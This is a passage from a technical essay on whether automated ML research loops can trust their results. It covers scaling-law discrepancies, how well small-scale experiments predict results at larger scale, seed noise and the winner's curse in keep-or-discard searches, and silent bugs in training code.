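Kaplan and colleagues' data gave an exponent a of 0.88, which they lowered to 0.73 after correcting for batch size. As *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) states their result, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Henighan, one of Kaplan's co-authors, and his colleagues studied several kinds of data and also concluded that the amount of data should grow much more slowly than model size.

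Developers built models accordingly. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about two tokens per parameter, according to *EfficientLLM* (2025). DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on about one token per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained over 400 models and found an exponent of about 0.5, which works out at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher and beat it on a wide range of tasks. For the same compute budget, Kaplan's uncorrected curve would have given a model with about 3.8 trillion parameters, trained on 26 billion tokens.

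*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) traced the source of the disagreement by reproducing Kaplan's result and then correcting one choice at a time, using models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. The table gives the results on one web dataset. R² is the share of the variation in the best model size that the fitted line accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit.

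| Set-up, with each row adding to the one above | Exponent a | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.835 | 0.999 |
| Counting the output layer's calculations | 0.706 | 0.998 |
| Shorter warm-up for small models | 0.602 | 0.993 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each budget | 0.571 | 0.998 |
| Learning rate, batch size and one optimiser setting tuned to each size, with no decay | 0.497 | 0.997 |

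The errors affected the smallest models most, so each one changed the slope of the fitted line. Leaving out the output layer understated the number of calculations by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. Kaplan's warm-up, the period in which the learning rate rises, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which was longer than the smallest models' entire training should have been. Because the batch size was large and fixed, those models also got only a few hundred updates. Learning-rate decay, which Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected as a cause, explained little.

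The worst answer in the table has the highest R², and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.82 to 0.85, so a program that accepted any law with a good fit would have accepted this one. Porian and colleagues got the right exponent from models of under a billion parameters, which means small experiments could have settled the question in 2020. But by 2024 researchers knew from Chinchilla which answer needed explaining.

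The rule of 20 tokens per parameter also leaves out the cost of running the model after training. It minimises loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. Meta trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, about 94 times the number the rule gives, because a small model is cheap to run.

### How much tuning a small model needs

The most optimistic recent work also emphasises tuning. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that scaling laws hold for models of only four million parameters, which train in under an hour on one GPU, and that researchers had missed them by tuning too little. A scaling law describes the best loss that each model size can reach. A researcher who tries only a few settings may get a loss well above that, by an amount that depends on luck, and this random variation makes the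 scaling law hard to detect.

The researchers drew hyperparameters at random, including the learning rate, batch size and weight decay, and trained more than 800 models at each of four sizes from 4 million to 34 million parameters. Then they fitted the scaling law with different amounts of tuning. With 4 settings per size, no law was visible, and with 16 they couldn't estimate one reliably. With 64 it was clear but imprecise. With 256 it was accurate, even for models of 268 million parameters, about eight times the size of the largest used in the fit.

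Larger models are less sensitive to the choice of settings. The share of random settings that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. By the random-search formula given earlier, a 95% chance of landing in that range requires 37 tries at the small size and 10 at the large one. The range is about twenty times the 0.005 gain in the learning-rate example, so precise comparisons need many more tries, whereas Autoresearch runs each edit only once.

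The extra tuning takes little compute because training compute grows with the square of model size when the amount of data grows in proportion. One run at a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million. Trying 256 settings on the smallest model therefore takes 0.4% of the compute of a single billion-parameter run. This suits automated research, since programs are good at running hundreds of small, similar experiments.

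Lourie and colleagues also report that the method of counting parameters makes little difference, whereas counting the output layer changed Porian's exponent by more than 0.1. Both findings can be right, because Lourie and colleagues judged a law by how well it predicted loss, and two laws may predict nearly the same losses while recommending different ways to split a budget.

Their method extrapolates reliably only over a short range. When they fitted the law to separate samples of 128 runs per size, the curves agreed near the data but diverged further out. Far enough out, the two penalty terms almost vanish, so comparing two models means comparing their estimated floors. Small models are far from the floor, and the estimates varied greatly from sample to sample.

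A comparison of two transformer designs shows how much this matters. The original transformer, on which today's language models are based, placed its normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network, after each main operation. Researchers later moved them before each operation, and took nearly three years to establish that this was better. Lourie and colleagues compared the two designs at 4 million, 34 million and 134 million parameters, and the newer one performed better. When they assumed that each design had its own floor, the fitted curves crossed beyond the sizes tested, and the older design eventually won. When they assumed a shared floor, the newer design stayed ahead. The data didn't show which assumption was right. Lourie and colleagues preferred the newer design because it won where they had data and was easier to tune. That was sensible, but it relied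 on their judgement, and the right answer was already known.

Their claims cover only changes to the model, with the training data held fixed. Choosing the data is at least as important, and most researchers do that by ranking the options in experiments of only one size.

### When the ranking flips

A small increase in model size can reverse a ranking. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) studies how often to repeat a limited supply of text. On text derived from Wikipedia, 36 repetitions beat 24 for a model of 35 million parameters, but at 80 million parameters, 24 beat 36 by a large margin, 0.139 nats per token.

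To find out how common reversals are, someone has to train the large models too, including those on the data that the small models rejected. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, did this for 25 collections of training text, with 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and three seeds, 1,050 models in all. They scored the small models by decision accuracy, the share of pairs that a small experiment ranks in the same order as the large one:

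decision accuracy = (pairs ranked in the same order at both sizes) / (all pairs)

Ranking the 25 collections with models of 150 million parameters gave a decision accuracy of about 80%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. This means that about 60 of the 300 pairs were in a different order from the one given by average performance on ten benchmarks at a billion parameters. Each small model took roughly 2% of the compute of a large one. Confusing two nearly equal collections does little harm, but decision accuracy counts it the same as a bad mistake.

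Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several sizes, and none led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking at one size. Lourie's results suggest this is because *DataDecide* set its learning rates and batch sizes by a rule of thumb instead of searching for the best at each size, which worsens small models' results most.

When datasets are compared using the same hyperparameters, the choice of hyperparameters can determine which dataset comes out ahead. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a model of 125 million parameters on a well-known web dataset and on a version with more of the duplicates removed. The original dataset gave the better model at one ordinary learning rate, but the stricter version did at a slightly higher one. Developers tune the learning rate for the data they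 finally choose, so it is more useful to know which dataset does best after tuning.

Their remedy is odd but cheap: train the small models with a learning rate 30 or more times lower than usual. After one update with learning rate η, the validation loss changes by about

−η (gᵥ · g) + (η²/2) (gᵀHg)

Here g is the gradient on the training data, gᵥ the gradient on the validation data, and H the curvature of the validation loss. The first term measures how far training on this data moves the model in a direction that also helps on the validation text. The second term depends on curvature and can reverse the order of two datasets when η is large. When η is tiny, the second term is negligible compared with the first. Small models trained this way ranked the data better, although they are poor language models, and their rank correlation with a tuned billion-parameter model rose above 0.95 across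 23 datasets. The comparison used validation loss, so it doesn't show that benchmark scores would rank the datasets in the same order.

### When the gain shrinks

A change can keep its rank at larger scale and still bring little improvement. The best-documented case is optimisers. AdamW has long been the standard, and many papers have claimed that a new optimiser trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimisers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. A speed-up of 1.4 means that AdamW needs 40% more training text to reach the same loss.

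Much of the advantage claimed for new optimisers over AdamW came from weak baselines. Several papers had taken AdamW's settings from the GPT-3 recipe. Changing the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters, a speedup as large as most of the gains those papers reported. Wen, Hall and colleagues tuned each optimiser's settings one at a time until nothing improved. After that, no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Lion, the optimiser that Google's program search found, ranged from slightly better than AdamW to 5% slower, and fell further behind as the models grew.

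The best rivals to AdamW, such as Muon and SOAP, treat a layer's weights as a matrix instead of adjusting each weight separately. Their speed-up fell from as much as 1.4 times on the smallest models to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, where it no longer improved benchmark scores. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. That is about six times the size of the largest model tested, and given Lourie's results, I would not rely on such a prediction.

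The ranking of optimisers also changed during training, with loss curves crossing as the learning rate fell. An optimiser that led halfway through could finish behind, so early-stopping methods such as Hyperband risk discarding one that would have finished ahead.

### Carrying settings to a larger model

In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute the shrinking gain instead to wrong settings on the larger models. Researchers usually tune a small model and convert its settings for the large one. A bad conversion makes a good optimiser look worse as the model grows.

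The best-known conversion rule is the maximal update parametrisation (μP), which specifies how to change hyperparameters as a network gets wider. Each number a layer produces is a weighted sum of its inputs. With an Adam-type optimiser, one update moves every weight by roughly the learning rate, and the effects on the sum mostly add up instead of cancelling. A layer with 16 times as many inputs therefore changes its output about 16 times as much per update. To keep the change the same, μP divides the learning rate by 16, so a rate of 0.004 for a hidden layer with 256 inputs becomes 0.00025 for one with 4,096. Other parts of the network and the starting values of the weights need their own rules.

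In a small experiment in *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization* (2025), the best learning rate fell as the network got wider under the standard parametrisation, but stayed the same under the maximal update parametrisation (μP). With μP, a researcher could therefore find the best learning rate on the narrow network and use it on the wide one.

Each optimiser needs its own rule for adjusting the learning rate as models grow. For Muon, the right learning rate depends on the ratio of a layer's outputs to its inputs, so it stays the same when both grow in proportion. Applying Adam's rule to Muon could needlessly cut the learning rate 16-fold. With the correct rules, Qiu, Chen and colleagues found speed-ups of about 1.4 times for Muon, SOAP and Shampoo, a related optimiser, in models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the standard parametrisation, the advantage quickly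 vanished as models grew. Small errors in loss matter because loss changes little with compute. They estimate that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute.

This doesn't fully answer Wen, Hall and colleagues, who had also adjusted their settings for size. They ran a full search at 1.2 billion parameters and found the adjusted settings nearly optimal, but they describe this check only for AdamW. If Muon's settings were slightly worse, its measured speed-up would be too small. The two studies also trained on different amounts of text. At a little over a billion parameters, Muon's speed-up could be 1.1 or 1.4, and neither study trained a larger model.

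μP doesn't make transfer automatic either. Its guarantees are for infinitely wide networks, and Qiu, Chen and colleagues found that the best learning rate could still shift at realistic widths unless they also limited the size of the updates. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research showing that transfer works mainly early in training unless one also adjusts weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero. μP also transfers only settings. It can keep a bad learning rate from spoiling a large-scale test of a new architecture, but someone still has to run that test to find out whether the architecture works.

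### When the effect is absent at small scale

Some improvements don't show up in small models. Very small models often score no better than chance on benchmarks, whether their training data are good or bad. Loss on generic text is a poor substitute for those scores when choosing data, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026).

How large a model must be to give a useful signal depends on the task. In *DataDecide*, small models predicted the ranking on the easier part of ARC using about 100,000 times less compute than the target models. On BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, predictions beat chance only when they came from partly trained versions of the billion-parameter target models.

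A finer metric recovers some of the missing signal. Accuracy counts an answer as right or wrong, but a small model may give the right answer slightly more probability long before it ranks that answer first. When Magnusson and colleagues scored small models by that probability, decision accuracy rose above 80% on five benchmarks, including MMLU and two programming benchmarks, with 0.01% of the target's compute, about what it takes to train a model with ten million parameters. The method didn't help on every task, and the noise in each benchmark also matters.

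A keep-or-discard loop drops any change that makes no difference to its score, even one that would have helped a large model. When a gain shrinks or reverses in a larger model, developers see it as soon as they scale up, but they don't learn that a dropped change would have helped, because nobody trains a large model with it. Magnusson and colleagues could count both kinds of mistake because they trained a billion-parameter model on every collection of training data, including those that did worse in the small experiments. At frontier scale, each such check would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

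## Telling a real improvement from random variation

Training the same recipe twice gives two different scores. Even if ideas always ranked in the same order on small models as on large ones, a single run of each idea could still put them in the wrong order by luck. The third premise of the checkable-work argument is that score differences are real, so a program that acts on scores needs a way to estimate how much of a difference is luck.

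### Where the variation comes from

Hardware can change a score, as can the initial weights and the data order, which both depend on the seed. A GPU may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and these tiny differences can grow over thousands of updates.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured sources of random variation on five tasks, including image classification and language understanding, by varying one source at a time over 200 training runs. Redrawing the examples used for training and testing changed the score most. New initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance, about the same as a new data order or a new round of hyperparameter tuning. The relative size of these effects differs between set-ups. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* (2026),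 a blogger trained seven extra copies of a small language model to find out whether his earlier improvements, the best of them only 2%, were luck. The initial weights affected the results quite a lot, but randomness during training had hardly any effect.

Results also vary with the choice of checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, evaluated the last 30 checkpoints of a billion-parameter model on the harder part of ARC, and the highest and lowest accuracies differed by 1.7 percentage points. Other sources of variation are which questions happen to be in the test and how someone turns an idea into code.

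Reinforcement learning researchers encountered this problem early. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson and colleagues warned that even averages over several seeds can mislead. They ran one algorithm ten times with the same settings and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper that Henderson's team reviewed had used five seeds or fewer, including their own. Bouthillier and colleagues later found that the variation on their tasks was about as large as the improvements that successive papers had claimed.

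### What 1,000 questions can show

If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a measured accuracy is the typical distance between that accuracy and what the model would score on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For an accuracy p on n questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). A model that answers 70% of 1,000 questions correctly has a standard error of 1.45 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 67% to 73%. Bouthillier and colleagues found that this formula closely matched the variation they saw when they redrew the data. The formula assumes that the model's errors are independent, so the true uncertainty is larger if the errors come in clusters.

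For two models tested on separate sets of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points. Testing both on the same questions is better, because the questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. If the models differ on a share q of the questions and their accuracies differ by Δ, the standard error is

SE = √((q − Δ²)/n)

Suppose the new model alone gets 60 of the 1,000 questions right and the old model alone gets 40. The new model leads by 2 points with a standard error of 1 point, so its lead is two standard errors. If each model had answered a different set of questions, the same lead would have been only one standard error. But even with shared questions, a gain of half a point would need about 16,000 questions to reach two standard errors, and many benchmarks are far smaller.

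These formulas describe two particular trained models. Adding questions can establish that one of these models beats the other, but showing that the new recipe would win again with another seed requires more training runs.

### A hundred changes that do nothing

A keep-or-discard loop turns modest noise into a convincing record of progress. Suppose the loop trains a baseline once and then tries 100 changes, none of which has any effect. Every score is the same true value plus independent noise of equal spread, and the loop keeps a change whenever its score beats the best so far. Counting the baseline as run 1, the best of the first k runs is equally likely to be any of them, so run k sets a new record with probability 1/k. The expected number of "improvements" is therefore

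1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101 = H₁₀₁ − 1 ≈ 4.2

where H₁₀₁ is the 101st harmonic number. The size of the noise doesn't appear in this sum, so halving the noise wouldn't reduce the count. On average, two of the 4.2 come in the first ten changes, so a chart of the best score improves quickly and then flattens, much as it does when research is going well and the easy gains run out.

The size of the apparent gain depends on the noise. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the best of 101 scores is on average 2.5 standard deviations better than the true value. If five-minute runs have a standard deviation of 0.002 bits per byte (BPB) across seeds, the loop then reports an average gain of 0.005 BPB, the same gain that the researcher in the first section got from raising her learning rate. Her result would be fairly good evidence if it came from a single comparison, since luck alone produces a lead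 that large only about 4% of the time, but it is also what she should expect from the best of 100 changes that do nothing.

Rerunning the programs distinguishes a real improvement from random variation. If she trains the final program again with a new seed, its expected score is its true value, so on average the whole gain disappears. With one new run of each program, there is still that 4% chance of a lead as large as the original. With five new runs of each, the chance is below one in 10,000, and the ten runs add about a tenth to the compute used by the search.

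Comparing new scores with a stored record can also make the loop reject real improvements. After 100 useless changes, the record is 2.5 standard deviations too good, so a change that truly improves the model by one standard deviation would beat it only about 7% of the time. Retraining the current best model for every comparison would remove this handicap, but the loop would accept more useless changes, because a useless change beats a fresh run of the baseline half the time. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, tried this on a version of autoresearch that ran on a Mac mini. A change that only renamed a variable passed 8 times in 20. Their runs were very noisy, with a typical standard deviation of 0.038 BPB, more than the entire gain in either of Karpathy's March sessions. With less noisy runs, the renamed variable would still pass about half the time, though by smaller margins.

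The same arithmetic gives a rough check on real projects. In the first autoresearch chart, the agent kept 15 of 83 changes. If none of the changes had any effect, it would have kept about four by chance, so luck can explain some of the 15 but not all of them. A Hacker News commenter noticed that the last "kept improvement" in Karpathy's plot was a change of random seed from 42 to 137.

### The winner's curse

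In most searches some changes help, some hurt and the rest do little. The top-scoring change tends to be both good and lucky, so its score overstates how good it is. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for its size. Let s be the standard deviation of the changes' true effects and e that of the noise. The share of the winner's apparent lead over the average change that is real is, on average,

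h² = s²/(s² + e²)

Half the lead is real when the true effects have the same standard deviation as the noise, but only a fifth is real when their standard deviation is half that of the noise. The formula assumes that each candidate's noise is independent and that the program scores the candidates on fresh data.

Hu and Tang studied small language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model writes four new versions, and a program keeps the best one if it beats the current version on a set of selection questions. The researchers also scored the results on 600 separate questions not used for selection. The first rewrite often helped because the starting instruction was a single sentence. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were improvements, depending on the model and task. With 16 selection questions, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher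 than on the separate ones. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points higher. Every round used the same selection questions, so part of this gap comes from overfitting to them.

Hu and Tang tested several rules that require stronger evidence before keeping a change, including one that picked a winner on half the questions and confirmed it on the other half. Over whole runs, none of them beat simply keeping whichever version scored better. One possible reason is that the current version's score is already inflated by luck, which makes it harder for a new version to beat, as in the example of the 100 useless changes. Strict rules also reject real gains. Measuring the total gain separately, by scoring only the first and the current instruction on 64 unused questions, did help. It removed the bias on average, though a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

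### Signal and noise in benchmarks

Random variation is a bigger problem on some benchmarks than on others. Heineman and colleagues measure this with the ratio of a benchmark's signal to its noise. The signal is the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models trained with similar compute, divided by the group's average score. The noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints, divided by that model's average score. If a group's scores range from 30% to 40% and average 35%, and a typical model's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across its last few checkpoints, the ratio is about 20.

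Measuring the noise from checkpoints takes little extra compute, because the checkpoints come from an existing run. To test whether they could replace runs with new seeds, the researchers trained 20 models with a billion parameters each, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that were noisy from checkpoint to checkpoint were also noisy across those runs.

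They then used the 25 training datasets from *DataDecide* to test whether the ratio predicts decision accuracy, the share of dataset pairs that small models rank in the same order as large ones. Neither signal nor noise predicted it well alone, but their ratio explained about 63% of the variance in decision accuracy between benchmarks. A benchmark is of little use for comparing models unless their scores differ by more than each score randomly varies.

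Heineman and colleagues tested three remedies:

- Drop the noisy parts of a benchmark. The 16 subjects of MMLU with the highest ratios gave a decision accuracy 2.6 points higher than all 57. Many of the noisiest subjects were ones in which other researchers had found wrong answer keys.
- Average the scores of several late checkpoints. For the average over 30 tasks, decision accuracy rose from 68.9% to 71.3%. This needs extra evaluation but no extra training.
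- Replace accuracy with the BPB of the correct answer, a finer metric like the one Magnusson and colleagues used. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the ratio rose from 1.2 to 7.0 and decision accuracy from 46% to 77%. Decision accuracy improved on 90% of benchmarks.

The third remedy had the largest effect, mainly on tasks that small models can hardly do. It also changes what the benchmark measures. A model may assign the right answer a higher probability than before and still never write it. A high ratio shows only that the benchmark separates models consistently, whatever the reason.

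### The same idea, coded again

Rerunning a program with a new random seed tests only that program, but a researcher often wants to test the idea behind it. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents write many independent programs for each written idea, such as filtering out some input columns or stopping training early. Across three rounds of experiments, the agents made 3,048 attempts on 31 tasks in which a program predicts a category from a table of data.

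The most informative round covered 18 tasks with four ideas each. For every idea, agents wrote five programs for selection and twelve more for comparison. Ning and colleagues chose the idea whose five programs did best on average, then tested the highest-scoring of those five on new data against the twelve comparison programs for the same idea. They did this once with agents on a tight budget of model calls and once with agents that could read and edit files over a longer session. The table gives the results in percentage points of accuracy.

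| | Tight budget | Longer session |
|---|---|---|
| Selected program's gain over the baseline | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Average gain of fresh programs for the same idea | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Advantage of the selected program | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 95% interval for the advantage | 0.08 to 0.82 | 0.05 to 1.12 |
| Advantage on the median task | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Lowest average advantage after removing one task | 0.20 | 0.14 |

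On average, then, more than half of the idea's apparent merit came from one way of coding it. But the averages depend heavily on a few tasks, and on the typical task the advantage was close to zero. When Ning and colleagues counted only programs that a language model judged faithful to the idea, the advantage in the longer sessions was 0.33 points, and removing one task cut it to 0.01. Their four main tests, which compared ways of choosing between ideas, showed no clear differences. The study is better evidence that such an advantage can occur than of how large it usually is.

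The selected program kept its advantage on new data, so the advantage was also more than a lucky score. A loop that carries the winning code forward keeps this advantage, but a researcher who reports that the idea works, or who asks an agent to rebuild it in another code base, should expect a smaller one.

Running each program with more seeds would have missed most of this variation. Between 69% and 83% of the programs scored exactly the same with all three seeds, while programs for the same idea typically differed by about a point. Writing and checking a new program took 2.6 to 3.7 times as long as running an extra seed. The researchers estimated that a second seed would have been the better use of time only if that ratio had been above roughly 10. The scores of large neural networks vary more with the seed, so the trade-off could be quite different for them.

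### More seeds or more ideas

A program that repeats its experiments tests fewer ideas. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) gives a standard formula for the number of paired runs needed to detect a true gap δ with a probability of 80%:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²

V is the variance of the difference within one pair. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.002 BPB and the seeds are independent, V is 0.000008. Detecting a true gain of 0.001 BPB then takes 63 runs of each version. At five minutes each, those 126 runs take ten and a half hours, so testing one small change takes a whole night of autoresearch.

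Whether it is worth repeating runs of the same idea depends on how much the ideas' true effects differ. The next table applies Hu and Tang's formula to a budget of 100 runs. It gives the average true gain, in units of the noise, of the idea with the best score, assuming the true effects are normally distributed around zero.

| Spread of true effects, relative to the noise | 100 ideas, 1 run each | 25 ideas, 4 runs each | 10 ideas, 10 runs each |
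|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.49 | 3.81 | 3.04 |
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.76 | 1.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Early in a project, when some changes make a large difference, running each one once is the best use of the budget. Repeating runs becomes worthwhile later, when the effects of the remaining changes are small compared with the noise. Autoresearch would do better to test many ideas once and repeat only those with the best results, much as successive halving does.

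*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (Jain and Linares, 2026) describes a system that checks results after the search. Its agent tunes programs that steer spacecraft and may base its decisions on single runs. When the agent stops, the system measures how much the baseline varies between seeds, reruns the best configurations with new seeds, and accepts a result only if the new average beats the baseline by at least two standard deviations of a single run. It then reverses the agent's edits one at a time to see which ones matter. On one problem, the gain was about 15 standard deviations. Five edits clearly contributed. Four others made no difference individually, but removing all four together made the result worse, so the system kept them.

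Almost any test would detect gains that large. But with five runs on each side, the same rule would reject a smaller true improvement, of one standard deviation, about 94% of the time. Karpathy's agent stacked about 20 changes, and a strict test of each one could have rejected many of them. His five runs of the combined version showed that the changes helped as a whole, but not which ones contributed.

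Contests have started to build such tests into their rules. According to the AI company Prime Intellect, one track of the speed contest from which Karpathy's agent borrowed ideas lets entrants change only the optimiser and its settings. Results must also clear a statistical noise threshold, to prevent people from hunting for lucky seeds. Sometimes no practical number of runs will separate the candidates. In the runs described in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), almost every serious candidate scored within noise of the baseline, and the choice between them had to be based on a separate audit of where each one did well or badly.

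Five fresh runs of each of two versions take 50 minutes if each run lasts five minutes, and nearly six days if each lasts 14 hours. At frontier scale, a company has only one score, so it has to use smaller models to judge how much of that score was due to chance.

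## Bugs, data leakage and contamination that corrupt results

Repeating an experiment with new seeds guards against luck but not a mistake in the code, because every repeat contains the same mistake. If the mistake shifts the score by the same amount each time, the false result looks unusually reliable. So the third premise, that differences in the score are real, also requires the code and data to be correct.

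Three kinds of fault can corrupt a result and still leave it looking plausible. With a silent bug, the code runs without an error message but doesn't do what its author intended. With data leakage, information from the evaluation data reaches the training procedure. With contamination, benchmark questions or answers were in a model's training data, usually because they were on the web when someone collected the training text. Contamination often happens at another company, long before the experiment, so the experimenter can't undo it by correcting her own code.

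Leakage and contamination nearly always raise the score. A silent bug in training code usually lowers it, since there are many more ways to make training worse than better, while a bug in evaluation code can raise or lower it. A keep-or-discard loop keeps any change that raises the score and discards any that lowers it, sometimes rejecting a good idea because of a bug in its implementation. Suppose each experiment has a 1% chance of containing an error that raises the score by more than any real improvement could. The chance of at least one such error in 100 experiments is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. After that error, the loop compares every real improvement with the inflated score and rejects it.

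*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin et al., 2026) describes a bug that misled Meta's search agent for Kaggle competitions. An agent's faulty handling of the labels produced a loss of exactly 0.0, a perfect score, and the search ranked that program best. Most people would distrust a loss of zero, but a bug that lowered the loss by only 0.005 bits per byte would look like ordinary progress.

### Why a network with a bug still trains

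The loss can fall during training even when the code has a bug. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss as the code computes it, whether or not that computation is correct. If one layer receives wrong gradients, the other layers partly compensate. An untrained model also has so much to learn that almost any learning lowers the loss. Nobody knows in advance what loss the correct code would reach, so a bug that raises the final loss from 2.07 to 2.10 looks like a slightly weaker recipe.

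*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme example from Amazon. When one training framework loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, it swapped the rows and columns of a weight matrix in all 32 of the model's experts, which are parallel sub-networks. The matrices are square, so dimension checks missed the swap. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48. By the ln V rule, uniform guessing would give a loss that high only with a vocabulary of 26 million tokens, so the damaged model was giving high probability to wrong tokens. Its loss still fell during training, and the run passed the checks for stable training.

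Another of Amazon's cases was harder to see because the loss looked normal while rounding erased weight updates. Programs often store weights in a 16-bit format called bf16 to save memory. Near 0.01, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so an update of 0.000005 leaves the stored weight unchanged. In one run with a learning rate of 0.000005, 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed in a step kept their old values. In a third case, the code left the token that ends a reply out of the loss, so the model never learned when to stop.

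### The gradient-accumulation error

The best-known recent silent bug was in code that much of the field uses. When a batch is too big for a GPU's memory, the program splits it into G smaller batches, adds up their gradients and then updates the weights once. The result should match training on the whole batch. If Lᵢ is the total loss over the tokens in small batch i, and mᵢ is the number of those tokens, the correct loss is

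(L₁ + … + L_G) / (m₁ + … + m_G)

Many programs instead averaged the averages:

(1/G) × (L₁/m₁ + … + L_G/m_G)

Averaging the small batches' average losses gives the same result as averaging over all tokens if every batch has the same number of tokens. Suppose one batch has 10 tokens with an average loss of 4 and the other has 90 tokens with an average loss of 2. The correct loss is (40 + 180)/100 = 2.2, but the average of averages is 3.0. Each token in the short batch also counts nine times as much toward the gradient as a token in the long one.

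According to Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), one researcher found the problem in 2021 and another rediscovered it in October 2024. In Unsloth's tests, splitting a batch of 16 into more pieces always gave a higher training loss. Unsloth also derives this result algebraically, but only by assuming that every text has the same total loss, which gives short texts a higher loss per token. If the short batch in the example had an average loss of 1, the faulty formula would understate the loss, giving 1.5 instead of 1.9.

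Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) describes a fix of a few lines to its Transformers library, which adds up the losses and divides once by the total number of tokens. Before the fix, two runs that differed only in how they split the batch could get different losses, and an agent comparing them might have concluded that it had found a better setting. A comparison between runs that split the batch in the same way could still be correct, because both had the same error.

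### How silent bugs come to light

Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, read 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras, a widely used interface to Google's TensorFlow, and found 77 reproducible silent bugs. The largest group, about 30%, were wrong calculations. One was the same averaging mistake as the gradient-accumulation error. Given three examples in batches of two, Keras averaged the batch losses of 10 and 9 to get 9.5. The correct figure was 9.67, because the first batch held two examples and the second held one. This bug affected only the reported loss, but it meant that changing the batch size changed a model's score. In another case, a model's accuracy dropped from 100% to 50% after the user saved and reloaded it.

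Those 77 bugs were all noticed and fixed, so they can't show how many remain, and they all come from one framework. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collected 88 silent errors from several sources and traced 32% to users' own code and another 32% to frameworks. The rest came from mathematical routines, hardware, compilers and other causes. An agent that writes flawless code would therefore still be exposed to most of these errors.

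One of the 88 affected BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights that Hugging Face trained on 384 GPUs for three and a half months. Some small layers had identical copies on several GPUs. A bug limited the size of the gradients on only one GPU, so the copies slowly drifted apart. Loss and accuracy looked normal, and the developers found the problem after ten days, while investigating something else. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model, merging the copies raised the test loss by 2.7% after 2,000 updates and by 4.7% after 4,000. By the estimate of Qiu, Chen and colleagues, gaps of that size correspond to a large difference in compute.

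TrainCheck, a tool by Jiang and colleagues, monitors what happens inside a training run in more detail than the loss shows. It records the behavior of training programs known to work, infers rules such as "these copies must stay equal", and raises an alarm when a new run breaks one. In their test on 20 real errors, it caught 18 within one training step. Existing methods caught two, according to the University of Michigan's *Improving AI models* (2025).

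Wen and colleagues at Amazon had similar results. They tested five new models on three training frameworks and found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. They first detected 29 of the silent problems by comparing one part of training at a time with a trusted reference, and only one by watching whole runs for instability. The loss curve is therefore a poor way to detect silent problems, even though researchers and agents look at it more than any other signal.

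### Leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, surveyed fields that use machine learning to make scientific claims. They found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting around 300 papers. They distinguish eight types in three groups:

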